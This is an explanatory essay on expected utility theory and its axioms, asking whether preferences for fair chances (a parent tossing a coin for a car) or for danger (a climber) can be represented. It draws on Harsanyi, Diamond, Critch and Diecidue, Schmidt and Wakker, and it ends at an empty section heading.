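# Fairness, thrill-seeking and expected utility: can values that depend on probabilities be represented?

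## What does expected utility theory require of preferences?

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. It assigns a number, called a utility, to each possible result of an option, multiplies each utility by the probability of that result, and ranks the options by the totals. Economists use it to model insurance and consumer demand, and many philosophers regard it as the leading theory of practical rationality. One long dispute about the theory concerns people who care about the probabilities themselves. A parent with one car to give away may want her two children to have an equal chance of getting it, and a mountain climber may want the climb to be dangerous. Whether the theory can represent such preferences depends on a few short axioms, which state what it requires of anyone's preferences.

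Expected utility theory grew out of work on gambling. In 1654, Pascal and Fermat valued a bet at its average payoff in money. Thoma's *Decision Theory* gives two reasons why later writers replaced money with utility. A fixed sum matters less to people who already have a lot, and some gambles have an infinite average payoff although hardly anyone would pay more than a small price to play them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* retells Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example of a ticket with a 50% chance of 20,000 ducats and a 50% chance of nothing. A rich man can sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for it, but a pauper cannot. The average payoff is 10,000 ducats for both, so the ticket's value to each must be an average of something other than money.

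### Outcomes, lotteries and mixtures

An outcome is a final result to which the theory attaches a utility. It need not be a sum of money or a selfish pleasure. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) called outcomes "consequences" and defined a consequence as "anything that may happen to the person". His examples include money, health, the well-being of others and the will of God. Most of the argument about fairness and thrill depends on how much the description of an outcome may include.

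A lottery, in the technical sense, is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, where the probabilities sum to one. In *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson counts a surgical operation as a lottery if a million similar patients have had it and 99% of the operations succeeded, because the patient can reasonably act as if she knew the probability. A sure thing is also a lottery, with one outcome at probability one.

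Lotteries can have other lotteries as prizes. If A and B are lotteries, the mixture pA + (1−p)B gives A with probability p and B otherwise. For example, you might get a ticket with a one-in-two chance of £100 if a fair coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails. Your overall chance of £100 is one in four, and the theory treats this two-stage lottery as the same lottery as a single ticket with a one-in-four chance of £100.

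### The four axioms

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person whose preferences obey a handful of conditions ranks lotteries as if she were calculating expected utilities. In the usual modern presentation there are four:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the person finds one at least as good as the other. If each is at least as good as the other, she is indifferent.
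- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, there is some probability p, strictly between 0 and 1, at which the mixture pA + (1−p)C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A is at least as good as B, then pA + (1−p)C is at least as good as pB + (1−p)C, whatever the lottery C and whatever the probability p.

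People have objected to all of these requirements. Robert Aumann, whom Stefánsson quotes, thought completeness was the most questionable, because a person may have no honest view about choices she will never face. Few people doubt transitivity, and its usual defence is the money pump argument. Suppose someone strictly prefers A to C, but finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B. She will trade A for B, trade B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. She then has A again but less money, and the cycle can repeat.

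Continuity looks too strong when one of the outcomes is death, because many people feel that they would not risk dying to win £10, however small the risk. But the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note they had dropped, and Stefánsson points out that crossing the street means taking a small risk of death for £10.

Independence matters most for what follows. The intuitive argument for it is that you never get both parts of a mixture. If the C branch comes up, your choice between A and B makes no difference, and if the other branch comes up, you get whichever you chose. So C should not affect the choice between A and B. Goods in a shopping basket are different, because you consume them together and one can spoil or improve another. The argument is good as long as everything you care about is contained in one branch or another. Someone who cares about how the chances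 are spread across the branches will reject that assumption.

Independence implies that a gamble between two equally good things is as good as either of them, at any odds. If A and B are equally good, then by independence so are the mixtures pA + (1−p)B and pB + (1−p)B. The second mixture is B, so the first is as good as B, and therefore as good as A.

### What the theorem delivers

The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern is that a person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a function u, giving a number to each outcome, such that she ranks every lottery by

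Σ p(x)u(x),

the sum, over all outcomes x, of the probability of x times its utility. The name for this property is linearity. Moving one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another changes the total by the same amount whether the starting probabilities were 1% and 99% or 50% and 50%.

The proof constructs the utility function. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets utility 0. By continuity, any outcome x in between is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the worst, and u(x) is the probability of the best outcome in that gamble. By independence, replacing each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble makes the lottery neither better nor worse. The result is a gamble between only the best and worst outcomes, in which the best has probability Σ p(x)u(x). Of two such gambles, the one with the higher chance of the best outcome is better, so this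 sum ranks the original lotteries.

In Stefánsson's example, a person likes apples best, bananas next and citrus fruit least, and finds a banana exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.75 chance of an apple and a 0.25 chance of citrus fruit. If we set the utility of an apple at 1 and of citrus fruit at 0, the utility of a banana is 0.75. We can then work out her attitude to lotteries she hasn't been asked about. A 40% chance of an apple, a 40% chance of a banana and a 20% chance of citrus fruit has expected utility 0.4 + 0.3 + 0 = 0.7, so she should prefer a certain banana, which has utility 0.75. With ten outcomes, eight comparisons like the one for the banana (the best and the worst need none) determine her ranking of infinitely many lotteries. The theory gets most of its practical power from these inferences, which depend on a banana keeping the value 0.75 in every lottery that includes one.

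The choice of 1 and 0 for the ends of the scale was arbitrary. The function u is unique only up to its unit and zero point. Multiplying every utility by a positive number, or adding a constant to all of them, doesn't change the ranking of lotteries, just as switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change which of two days is warmer. It is therefore meaningless to say that one outcome has twice as much utility as another, though we can meaningfully compare differences in utility, for example by saying that the step from citrus fruit to banana is three times the step from banana to apple.

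However, a ranking of outcomes is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with the choice of whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Suppose being dry without the umbrella has utility 10, being dry but carrying it has 5, and being wet has 0. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so taking it is better. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, the outcomes are ranked the same way, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so leaving it is better.

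### Ordinary risk aversion is allowed

Expected utility theory doesn't require anyone to accept fair bets, which are bets whose average payoff is zero. Suppose a person has £10,000, and the utility of her wealth is its square root. This function is concave, meaning that each additional pound adds less utility than the one before. Someone offers her a bet with an even chance of winning or losing £5,000.

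If she declines, her utility is the square root of 10,000, which is 100. If she accepts, she has an even chance of ending with £15,000 (utility about 122.5) or £5,000 (about 70.7), for an average utility of about 96.6, so she declines. If she were forced to take the bet, she would pay up to about £670 to get out of it. The possible win would have to rise to about £6,716 for her to accept. A convex function, on which each additional pound adds more utility than the last, would make her a keen gambler. Milton Friedman and Savage used a curve that is convex for small sums and concave for large ones to explain why some people both visit casinos and insure their houses.

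In this calculation the risk itself has no value, good or bad. The bet is unattractive because the pounds she might lose matter more to her than the pounds she might win. She is averse to risk in money but neutral about risk in utility, as the theory requires of everyone, so any lottery with an expected utility of 100 is as good to her as £10,000 for certain.

Concave utility probably cannot fully explain real people's caution, as an argument by the economist Matthew Rabin shows. Someone who turns down an even chance of losing $10 or winning $11 because of concave utility must value the eleventh dollar above her present wealth at no more than 10/11 of the tenth-to-last dollar she already has. If she would also refuse the bet when somewhat richer, the discount applies again, and it compounds quickly. By Rabin's theorem, as Stefánsson reports it, a person who at every level of wealth refuses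 an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105 must also refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum. Hardly anyone is that cautious, though plenty of people would turn down the small bet.

### Values that vary with the probability

A different kind of attitude puts the probability inside the utility. Instead of Σ p(x)u(x), the value of a lottery becomes

Σ p(x)u(x, p),

where the p inside the utility stands for the probabilities in the lottery that produced x. The same prize can now be worth more or less depending on how likely it was. The parent and the climber both seem, at first sight, to have values like this.

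An invented case shows why the difference is more than notation. Suppose someone values a prize more the less likely it was, so that its utility is 1 + (1−p)/2 when its probability is p. A certain prize has utility 1, and a prize won on a coin toss has utility 1.25. Getting nothing has utility 0, and a consolation gift has utility 0.6 whatever its probability. An even chance of the prize is worth 0.5 × 1.25 = 0.625 to her, so she prefers it to the gift. Now mix each option, half and half, with the prize itself. The even chance becomes a three-in-four chance of the prize, worth 0.75 × 1.125, or about 0.84. The gift becomes an even chance of gift or prize, worth 0.3 + 0.625 = 0.925. She now prefers the option with the gift, although both options were mixed with the same thing in the same proportion. That violates independence, so by the theorem no assignment of fixed utilities to these outcomes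 can reproduce her ranking.

The problem arises at the step in the proof that replaces each outcome with an equally good gamble. Replacing the gift with a gamble for the prize raises the overall probability of the prize, which changes how much the prize is worth to her.

The more general formula also has a weakness, because it excludes almost no rankings. If numbers can represent a ranking of lotteries, with V(p) as the number for lottery p, then setting u(x, p) equal to V(p) for every outcome x reproduces the ranking, since the probabilities sum to one. Anyone using the formula therefore has to add an account of how utility varies with probability.

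### Two assumptions that are easy to miss

The theorem applies to a person who ranks every lottery on the set of outcomes, not only those she is likely to face. If she ranks lotteries A and B, she must also rank every mixture of them. Adding one new outcome therefore requires her to rank every lottery that combines it with the existing outcomes, at all possible odds. This idealisation is harmless for sums of money, but less so when the description of an outcome includes how it came about, because some of the required combinations then make little sense.

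She must also not care about the source of the randomness. *VNM expected utility theory*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, warns that the theorem's proof fails unless the agent knows the probabilities and they come from a random process whose results do not matter to her in themselves. Formal treatments make this assumption in the rule about two-stage lotteries. Stefánsson lists this rule as a separate axiom, the reduction of compound lotteries, and describes it as often forgotten. It requires that winning £5,000 if a coin lands heads three times in a row be exactly as good as winning £5,000 if someone draws the one yellow ball from an urn of eight, since the chance is one in eight either way. A person who enjoys the suspense of three tosses, or who thinks one procedure more respectful than the other, may not find them equally good. The economist Ken Binmore identified this axiom as the source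 of the theory's assumption that people are neutral about the act of gambling.

### When nobody supplies the probabilities

Savage's version of the theory is for people who are not given probabilities, such as someone betting on a football match, unlike a roulette player, who knows that each number has a probability of 1/37. Its options are acts, which assign an outcome to each state of the world, where a state is a way things might turn out that the person does not control. Savage showed how to derive both a utility function and a probability function, which represents the person's degrees of belief, from her preferences among acts, provided they obey his axioms. The counterpart of independence is the sure-thing principle, on which an outcome that two acts share in some event should make no difference to the choice between them. *The Sure Thing Principle* (2022) quotes Savage's example of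 a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republican candidate would win the coming election, would also buy it if he knew the Democrat would win, and so concludes that he should buy it. In the table below, anyone who finds g at least as good as f must find g′ at least as good as f′, because only the shared right-hand entry has changed. Savage's framework also contains state dominance, the rule that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good in every state. Savage saw no point in even counting acts with the same consequences in every state as different acts.

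| Act | If E happens | If E does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| f | X | Z |
| g | Y | Z |
| f′ | X | W |
| g′ | Y | W |

Under stochastic dominance, a similar-sounding rule about probabilities, raising the probability of better outcomes at the expense of worse ones never makes a lottery worse. Suppose one bet pays £10 if a fair coin lands heads and another pays £9 if it lands tails. Neither bet is better in every state, since each pays only when the other doesn't. But as lotteries they are an even chance of £10 and an even chance of £9, so the first is better by stochastic dominance. Every expected utility maximiser obeys the rule, because shifting probability towards an outcome with a higher utility raises expected utility. According to *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, theorists have usually regarded stochastic dominance as a minimal requirement of rationality, even for models that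 only aim to describe behaviour.

### Predicting choices and advising on them

The axioms can be used to predict what people will do or to set a standard for what they should do, and evidence against one use need not count against the other. The theory fails to predict what people do in many real situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but says it does not settle how people ought to choose. According to Stefánsson, the dominant view among economists is that explaining behaviour may require another theory, but that expected utility is still unchallenged as a standard of rational choice. Many philosophers disagree with the second claim.

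Thoma further divides the prescriptive use into judging an action rational because it had the highest expected utility and calculating expected utilities to decide what to do. If most people calculate badly and do better with rules of thumb, the theory might be a good standard for judging actions but a poor method for choosing them.

One argument for accepting the standard appeals to the long run. Over many independent repetitions of the same gamble, the average utility per round is very likely to be close to the expected utility, so choosing by expected utility should give good results. But people choose a career or a spouse once or a few times, and it isn't obvious why the average over a thousand imaginary repetitions should matter to a single choice. The other argument is that the axioms are compelling in themselves, and here a person's considered preferences count as evidence. Savage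 compared his postulates to logic. He wanted to use them "to police my own decisions for consistency" and to base complicated decisions on simpler ones. But he also imagined a reasonable person who openly breaks the postulates because they go against his taste, and who thinks it more sensible to follow his taste than somebody's theory. Savage conceded that he could not really refute such a person and could offer only his own experience. When he noticed that he preferred f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt much the same discomfort as when he found a contradiction among his beliefs, and one of the three preferences then proved easy to give up.

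## Why does a preference for fair chances conflict with it?

Andrew Critch's essay *VNM expected utility theory* gives the example of a parent who has one car to give away and two children who want it. She doesn't mind which of them gets it, perhaps because they need it equally and would enjoy it equally. But she would rather toss a fair coin than pick a child herself, because the toss gives each of them an equal chance. This preference violates the independence axiom.

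Doody (2023), in *Risk-taking and tie-breaking*, finds it intuitively permissible to toss a coin between two options when you are indifferent between them. Expected utility theory allows this too, because the toss is then exactly as good as either option. The parent's preference conflicts with the theory because the parent thinks the toss is better than either option.

### The contradiction, step by step

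S is the outcome in which the son gets the car, and D is the outcome in which the daughter gets it. The coin toss is the lottery F = ½S + ½D.

1. S and D are equally good, because the parent is indifferent between them.
2. Mix each of them, half and half, with S. By independence, the mixtures ½S + ½S and ½D + ½S are equally good.
3. The mixture ½S + ½S is just S, since the son gets the car either way. The mixture ½D + ½S is F.
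4. So F and S are equally good. But the parent strictly prefers F to S, which is a contradiction.

The conflict remains if the parent slightly prefers giving the car to one child, which is more realistic than the exact indifference in step 1. Let the utility of S be s and the utility of D be d. A lottery that gives the son the car with probability p is worth ps + (1−p)d. This is an average of s and d, so it is never higher than the larger of the two, whatever s and d are. If s is 10 and d is 9, for example, the fair toss is worth 9.5, which is better than giving the car to the daughter but worse than giving it to the son.

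Independence gives the same result without any numbers. Suppose S is at least as good as D. Then, by independence, mixing S with S is at least as good as mixing D with S in the same proportion. The first mixture is just S, and the second is a lottery between the two children, so S is at least as good as every such lottery. This argument doesn't use continuity, so giving up continuity doesn't help the parent.

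The conflict also appears in a graph of the lottery's value as the son's chance of getting the car goes from 0 to 1. Under expected utility theory the graph is a straight line, so unless it is flat, its highest point is at one end. But the parent values the lottery most when the chance is in the middle. Karni (1996), in *Social welfare functions and fairness*, draws a curve like this, where each person's position is worth the square root of his or her chance and the lottery's value is the sum of the two. The table compares this curve with the expected utility line for utilities of 10 and 9.

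| Son's chance of the car | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility (s = 10, d = 9) | 9 | 9.25 | 9.5 | 9.75 | 10 |
| Sum of square roots of the chances | 1 | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.37 | 1 |

### The same conflict without mixtures

The parent also violates state dominance, which compares options state by state. This is a weaker requirement than independence, and someone who has other reasons to reject independence might still want to keep it. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, show the conflict by setting the outcomes of each option beside the chances it gives to each person. For the car, the comparison looks like this:

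| Option | If heads | If tails | Son's chance | Daughter's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it to the son | Son has car | Son has car | 1 | 0 |
| Give it to the daughter | Daughter has car | Daughter has car | 0 | 1 |
| Toss the coin | Son has car | Daughter has car | ½ | ½ |

Whether the coin lands heads or tails, all three options lead to one child having the car, and the parent doesn't mind which child it is. So by state dominance the three options are equally good. This reasoning has some appeal, because whatever the parent does, one child will drive tomorrow and the other will take the bus.

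But it leaves out the last two columns, which contain her reason for tossing the coin. Being indifferent about who has the car doesn't commit her to being indifferent about how the chances are spread. Bradley and Stefánsson think that her preference is rationally permissible, though not required. They also point out that to prefer the toss, she must value half a chance of the car more than half as much as the car itself. If she valued it exactly half as much, two half-chances would be worth the same as one car, and the toss would have no advantage.

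### From Harsanyi to Diamond and Machina

The example began as an objection to a theorem about society as a whole. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) considered how to rank social policies from a moral point of view that gives everyone's interests equal weight. He assumed that each individual's preferences among lotteries obey the axioms of expected utility theory, that social preferences obey them too, and that society is indifferent between two lotteries if every individual is. From these assumptions he derived that social utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Epstein and Segal (1992) report in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* that there is some dispute about whether this amounts to an argument for utilitarianism, the moral theory that we should maximise total well-being. But the mathematical result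 is striking because none of the assumptions involves adding one person's utility to another's.

In the two-page comment *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) objected to the assumption that social preferences obey independence. Suppose a government has one unit of an indivisible good to give to one of two identical people, A and B. Whoever gets the good has a utility of 1, and the other person has a utility of 0. Total utility is 1 whether the government gives the good to A or to B. If it tosses a coin, each person has an expected utility of ½, so the total is still 1. Under Harsanyi's theory, the government therefore has no reason to prefer the toss, but many people would say the toss is better because it gives both A and B a fair chance.

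Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, traces this criticism from Diamond to the economist Amartya Sen, who elaborated it in 1970. Both thought that the sure-thing principle, the counterpart of independence in Savage's theory, fails for social decisions, but allowed that it might hold for an individual's own choices.

The problem is hard to keep out of individual choice, though, as an example from Machina (1989), *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, shows. In Karni's version, a mother has one ticket to Disney World and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which child gets it, but she strictly prefers to toss a coin. Critch's example of a parent is the same except for the names and the prize. The mother is a single person with ordinary preferences about her own family, so anyone who accepts Diamond's objection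 for governments needs a reason not to accept it for her. (Once the coin has landed, she may be tempted to toss it again, which is a separate problem about choices over time.) Fudenberg and Levine (2010) credit the example to Diamond and Machina, and prove more general versions of the conflict in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*.

### What is the coin toss for?

People who agree that the toss is better may disagree about why. One answer is that an equal chance is good in itself. A parent who thinks so should prefer a fair coin to a biased one, and a coin with a 60% chance of heads to one with a 90% chance.

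Another answer is that both children have a claim to the car. The parent can satisfy only one claim, but an equal chance at least gives the loser something in recognition of their claim. Epstein and Segal quote Judge Baldwin, who reasoned this way at the trial of a seaman called Holmes. After a ship sank in 1841, Holmes had helped force some passengers out of an overloaded longboat. Baldwin held that the crew should have chosen the victims by lot, because only in some such way are "those having equal rights put upon an equal footing". On this view, the case for an equal chance depends on the claims being equal. If the son needs the car to get to work and the daughter wants it for weekends, the parent should probably give it to the son.

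The judge also said that drawing lots guards against "partiality and oppression", and a parent may likewise toss a coin to avoid favouritism. Bradley and Stefánsson describe equal chances as a natural way of treating people impartially when they can't share the good. But the parent could also avoid favouritism without equal chances, by asking a neighbour who has never met the children to decide, or by following a rule she adopted before they were born. If she would be just as happy with either method, then she cares about how she makes the decision, and equal chances are only one way of making it well.

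All of these reasons differ from the practical benefits of a lottery. In Karni's example of a military draft, recruits who think the selection was fair may have higher morale, and the army may perform better. Epstein and Segal add that lotteries limit the opportunities for corruption and prejudice. Expected utility theory can represent these benefits because they are further results of the lottery. An army with good morale is a different outcome from an army with bad morale, so it can have a higher utility. Similarly, the parent may toss the coin because her daughter would resent a decision in her brother's favour but would accept losing a toss. "The son has the car and his sister resents it" and "the son has the car and his sister accepts it" are then different outcomes. The derivation above doesn't apply, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the outcomes the parent would get by picking.

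Removing the audience tests whether the mother values the fair chance itself. Karni has her choose between tossing the coin in front of the children and tossing it alone in another room, then announcing who gets the ticket. The chances are the same either way, but she might prefer the public toss. If she sees no point in the private one, she cares about what the children know and feel, or about looking fair. If she prefers even a private toss that nobody will ever find out about to picking Abigail, she has the kind of preference that conflicts with independence.

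### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi rejected the objection. In the subtitle of *Nonlinear social welfare functions* (a 1974 working paper, published as an article in 1975), he asked whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", that is, from the axioms of expected utility theory. In *Bayesian decision theory and utilitarian ethics* (1978), he argued that these axioms are inescapable for policy decisions. But that is the point in dispute, since Diamond's supporters think the spread of chances across the branches of a lottery has a value of its own.

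In the 1975 article, Harsanyi also advised that egalitarians who find a sum of utilities too insensitive to inequality should reject his individualistic assumption about how social preferences depend on individual preferences, and keep the axioms of rationality. This may suit someone who dislikes adding up utilities, but it does not help the parent, because the four steps above used only independence and her own indifference between the children.

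His more interesting argument is that even if it were valuable to distribute things by chance, artificial lotteries would be superfluous, because accidents of birth and personal history have already distributed them that way. Epstein and Segal quote him asking why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". If this is right, the parent can give the car to her firstborn without being unfair, since chance already determined which child was born first.

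This defence of independence has a gap. Nature's lottery can make ours unnecessary only if it has already achieved something worthwhile, which means that chances matter. Epstein and Segal say they agree with Harsanyi about the relative merits of natural and artificial lotteries, and disagree only about whether some form of lottery is desirable.

Epstein and Segal test the argument on several cases, including one of Harsanyi's own, in which genetic engineers could reshuffle everybody's genes at random. Most people would agree with him that this is no better than leaving the genes as they are. Epstein and Segal reply that a lottery is an improvement only when the possible results are equally good from society's point of view. Before birth, it doesn't matter who gets which genes, so a random allocation is best. Once nature has carried it out, people no longer have equal claims to the best genes,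 so a second draw would gain nothing. They add, following Sen, that it is the utilitarian who has the strange view here, since his theory implies that reshuffling the genes is just as good as leaving them alone.

Their next case is closer to the parent's. The army must draft one of two people who are identical except that one has green eyes and the other has blue. Someone might propose always drafting the green-eyed person, on the grounds that a natural lottery had already assigned the eye colours. Epstein and Segal answer that if society already had such a rule, it would no longer be indifferent between the two. If it is still indifferent, a lottery is better. Their theory doesn't determine which of these situations a society is in.

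Timing probably explains part of the difference. An official who adopts the eye-colour rule after meeting both recruits can choose the rule to favour one of them, which a coin toss would prevent. The parent is in the same position if she announces a rule about firstborns on the day she gives away the car. But timing doesn't explain everything, and Epstein and Segal still need to say when past luck ends a person's claim to an equal chance. Being born into a poor family is also a matter of past luck, yet few people would conclude that a child born into one has no claim to an equal chance of a place at a good school.

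The last case assumes that organ transplants are free of risk and cost. When someone's kidney fails, society could leave things as they are, or choose a healthy person at random and force the two to swap kidneys. One person has a failed kidney either way, so the utilitarian is again indifferent. Epstein and Segal think the forced swap is worse, because the two people have already been through life's lottery and no longer have equal rights to the healthy kidney. The swap is surely worse, but most people would give a simpler reason, that the kidney belongs to the person it is in. The case therefore counts against Harsanyi's indifference but gives little support to the idea that an earlier lottery is what makes the swap worse.

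### Is the preference only a tie-breaker?

Critch defends independence differently, by reinterpreting indifference. Someone may always choose green socks over red ones but refuse to give up even the smallest chance of immortality to get them. He suggests that, on a scale that includes immortality, we should count her as indifferent between the socks. Calling two options equally good then means only that she wouldn't give up any probability of the important things to get one rather than the other. The parent can be indifferent between S, D and F in this sense and still toss the coin, since the toss doesn't reduce her chance of getting the important things.

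How much she concedes by being indifferent depends on the other possible outcomes. If they include a death, her indifference may mean only that she wouldn't increase the risk of death for the sake of a toss. If the outcomes are only about who gets a car, it means she won't accept any extra risk that neither child gets one. Critch illustrates this with a lottery that gives the car to the son or the daughter with probability 49% each, and to nobody with probability 2%. If either child getting the car has utility 1 and no car has utility 0, the lottery is worth 0.98, so she can't prefer it to giving the car to her son, which is worth 1.

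Suppose instead that a car is worth 1.05 to her when an even toss decides who gets it. Critch's lottery, with its 2% risk that nobody gets the car, is then worth 0.98 × 1.05, or about 1.03, so she prefers it to picking her son. She would even accept a risk of nearly 5%. If she would accept any risk at all, even one in a thousand, fairness is more than a tie-breaker for her.

A pure tie-breaker also conflicts with continuity. If the toss is strictly better than S, and S is better than no car, then by continuity some gamble between the toss and no car is exactly as good as S, and that gamble includes some risk of no car. More generally, Fudenberg and Levine point out that people who value fairness and have continuous preferences will make a small sacrifice for fairness. Critch accepts the conflict because he regards continuity as the theory's biggest shortcoming as a standard of rationality.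 He cites Melvin Hausner's 1952 theory, which uses a second utility function to break ties in the first.

But Hausner's theory keeps independence, so it can't represent the parent either. On the second utility function, as on the first, the toss is worth the average of S and D. Her tie-breaker has to come from outside both functions. In a footnote Critch concedes that neither theory can usefully model a preference of this sort. (He also considers counting a car won by a toss as a different outcome from a car simply handed over, which is a separate proposal.)

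He still thinks she can reasonably refuse the 2% risk, because she has another way to be fair. She can toss a coin in her head, give her son the car, and favour her daughter on some later occasion. That would even out what the children end up with over the years, which is a different aim from giving them equal chances now. It also requires a later occasion, which a family will usually have but a conscript who dies in the war will not.

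## Why does a taste for risk conflict with it?

A taste for risk can produce a conflict like the parent's in someone who is thinking only of herself. *How Valuable are Chances?* (Stefánsson and Bradley, 2015) describes an experienced mountain climber called Ann. She strongly prefers to avoid death and injury, but she places little value on a climb without danger, because facing danger is part of what she values about climbing. She refuses climbs that are too dangerous, and she most likes a risk that is high enough to require courage but not foolish to take.

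Suppose a climb can end only with Ann safe on the summit or dead, and the risk of death she likes best is 1%. Expected utility theory can't represent this preference, for the same reason it can't represent the parent's. If the summit is better than death, expected utility falls in a straight line as the risk of death rises, so the best risk is always zero.

Ann also violates stochastic dominance, since she prefers the option that makes the worse outcome more likely. The parent does the same if she would slightly rather give the car to her son but tosses a coin anyway, because the toss creates a 50% chance of the outcome she likes less.

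### Danger or excitement?

A defender of expected utility theory can answer that Ann values danger only for what it brings, such as excitement, pride or the admiration of other climbers. The theory can handle these goods in the same way as the morale of an army. Stefánsson and Bradley think this answer gets the explanation backwards. Ann's excitement is a by-product, and she would value a simulated climb much less than a real one even if it excited her just as much. Pride and respect depend on the danger even more directly, because Ann wants other people's respect only if she deserves it, and she thinks she deserves it for having faced a real risk.

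The simulator tests Ann's preferences in the same way that the private coin toss tested the mother's. Many real climbers might be unlike Ann, who would turn down a rope that made falls harmless without making the climb any easier. Some climbers want a difficult climb and accept the danger because difficult climbs are usually dangerous. They would welcome the rope, and expected utility theory can represent their preferences.

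### Love of risk and love of danger

Economists noticed early that the theory treats gamblers and people like Ann differently. Marschak (1950), in *Rational Behavior, Uncertain Prospects, and Measurable Utility*, derived expected utility maximisation from four postulates and concluded that they allow gambling but not "love of danger". Royden, Suppes and Walsh (1959), in *A Model for the Experimental Measurement of the Utility of Gambling*, explain the distinction. Of two investments with the same average return, a lover of risk prefers the one whose returns are more spread out. A lover of danger prefers a high probability of an undesirable outcome to a low one, as someone playing Russian roulette does.

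Anyone with a convex utility function for money is risk-loving. If the utility of £x is x², for example, she prefers an even chance of £100 or nothing to a sure £50, because the second £50 is worth three times as much to her as the first. But she would rather have a sure £100 than toss the coin, whereas a person who likes gambling for its own sake might prefer to toss it.

This makes a taste for gambling hard to measure. Royden and colleagues defined a person's utility of gambling as the sure sum she finds exactly as good as an even-chance gamble, minus the gamble's average payoff. The person with utility x² finds a sure £70.71 as good as the toss for £100, so her utility of gambling is about £21, even though she obeys every axiom. Royden and colleagues acknowledged this point, which came from Marschak. A utility of gambling conflicts with the theory only if it is something other than the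 curvature of the utility function.

### A "specific utility of gambling"

Von Neumann and Morgenstern knew that their theory left out a taste for risk. They wrote that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose mathematical expectation we can legitimately calculate, so a "specific utility of gambling" could not "be formulated free of contradiction on this level". In a footnote they admitted that this might seem paradoxical, but thought that anybody who had seriously tried to find axioms for the concept would probably agree.

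The idea was older. In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall complained that the pleasures of gambling tend to produce a restless, feverish character, unsuited to steady work. The philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote of an "eagerness or reluctance to bet". In *An Operational Approach to Uncertainty, Utility, and Subjective Probability*, Fellner identifies this with von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility of gambling. He grants that the theory is much simpler without a utility of gambling, but he thinks leaving it out is a serious loss, because the theory then omits people's reaction to uncertainty. In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities, Risk Taking, and Welfare*, Harsanyi (1987) accepts that the theory disregards the utility of the act of gambling, and complains that people often forget this and so misinterpret its utility functions.

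Hardly anyone turned the idea into a formal theory. One obstacle was that an unrestricted term for the pleasure of gambling can fit any choices, so it predicts nothing. In *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*, Enrico Diecidue, Ulrich Schmidt and Peter Wakker suggest another reason. When they restricted the term enough to make it testable, it implied that people violate stochastic dominance. They speculate that this was the contradiction von Neumann and Morgenstern had in mind.

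### One utility for certainty, another for risk

In their model a person has two utility functions, and which one she uses depends on whether there is any risk:

- A sure outcome x has the value v(x).
- A risky lottery has the value Σ p(x)u(x), the expectation of u.

She likes gambling where u(x) is higher than v(x) and dislikes it where u(x) is lower. When every option is risky, she obeys the independence axiom and maximises expected utility. The model therefore departs only slightly from the standard theory, but it does so abruptly. She values a sure £50 using v, but switches to u if there is even a one-in-a-billion chance of getting something else. Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker find this psychologically plausible because people see a sure thing as different in kind from a gamble, however small the risk.

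Stochastic dominance requires a fixed ranking of outcomes from better to worse, so u and v have to rank them in the same order. This is a natural assumption for sums of money, but it can fail for other outcomes. In a study by Han Bleichrodt and Jose Luis Pinto, participants preferred death to a severely impaired state of health after a stroke, but they preferred a 25% chance of that state to a 25% chance of death when they would otherwise recover fully.

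### The proof

Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker prove that when u and v rank outcomes in the same order, the person obeys stochastic dominance only if she maximises ordinary expected utility, with v equal to u.

Take any outcome x for which there is a better outcome y. Consider a lottery that gives y with a small probability p and x otherwise. It can only turn out as well as x or better, so by stochastic dominance it is at least as good as x for certain:

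p·u(y) + (1−p)·u(x) ≥ v(x).

This is true however small p is. As p shrinks towards zero, the left-hand side approaches u(x), so u(x) cannot be lower than v(x).

Now take an outcome z that is worse than x, and a lottery that gives z with a small probability p and x otherwise. This lottery can only turn out as well as x or worse, so

p·u(z) + (1−p)·u(x) ≤ v(x).

Letting p shrink again shows that u(x) cannot be higher than v(x). So u and v are equal for every outcome if some other outcome is better than it and another is worse.

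That leaves the best and worst outcomes, if they exist. The best outcome might have a higher v than u, but the difference never affects a choice, because getting the best outcome for certain is better than any lottery that might give something worse. So we can lower its v to match its u without changing any preference, and likewise raise the worst outcome's v to match its u.

The proof assumes only that better prizes make a lottery better, and that a lottery almost certain to give x is worth almost exactly u(x). The result therefore applies not only to expected utility but also to most theories that replace probabilities with weights. Dropping the rule about two-stage lotteries, as von Neumann and Morgenstern suggested elsewhere in their book, doesn't avoid the result, because every lottery in the proof has a single stage.

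### Betting on odd and even at once

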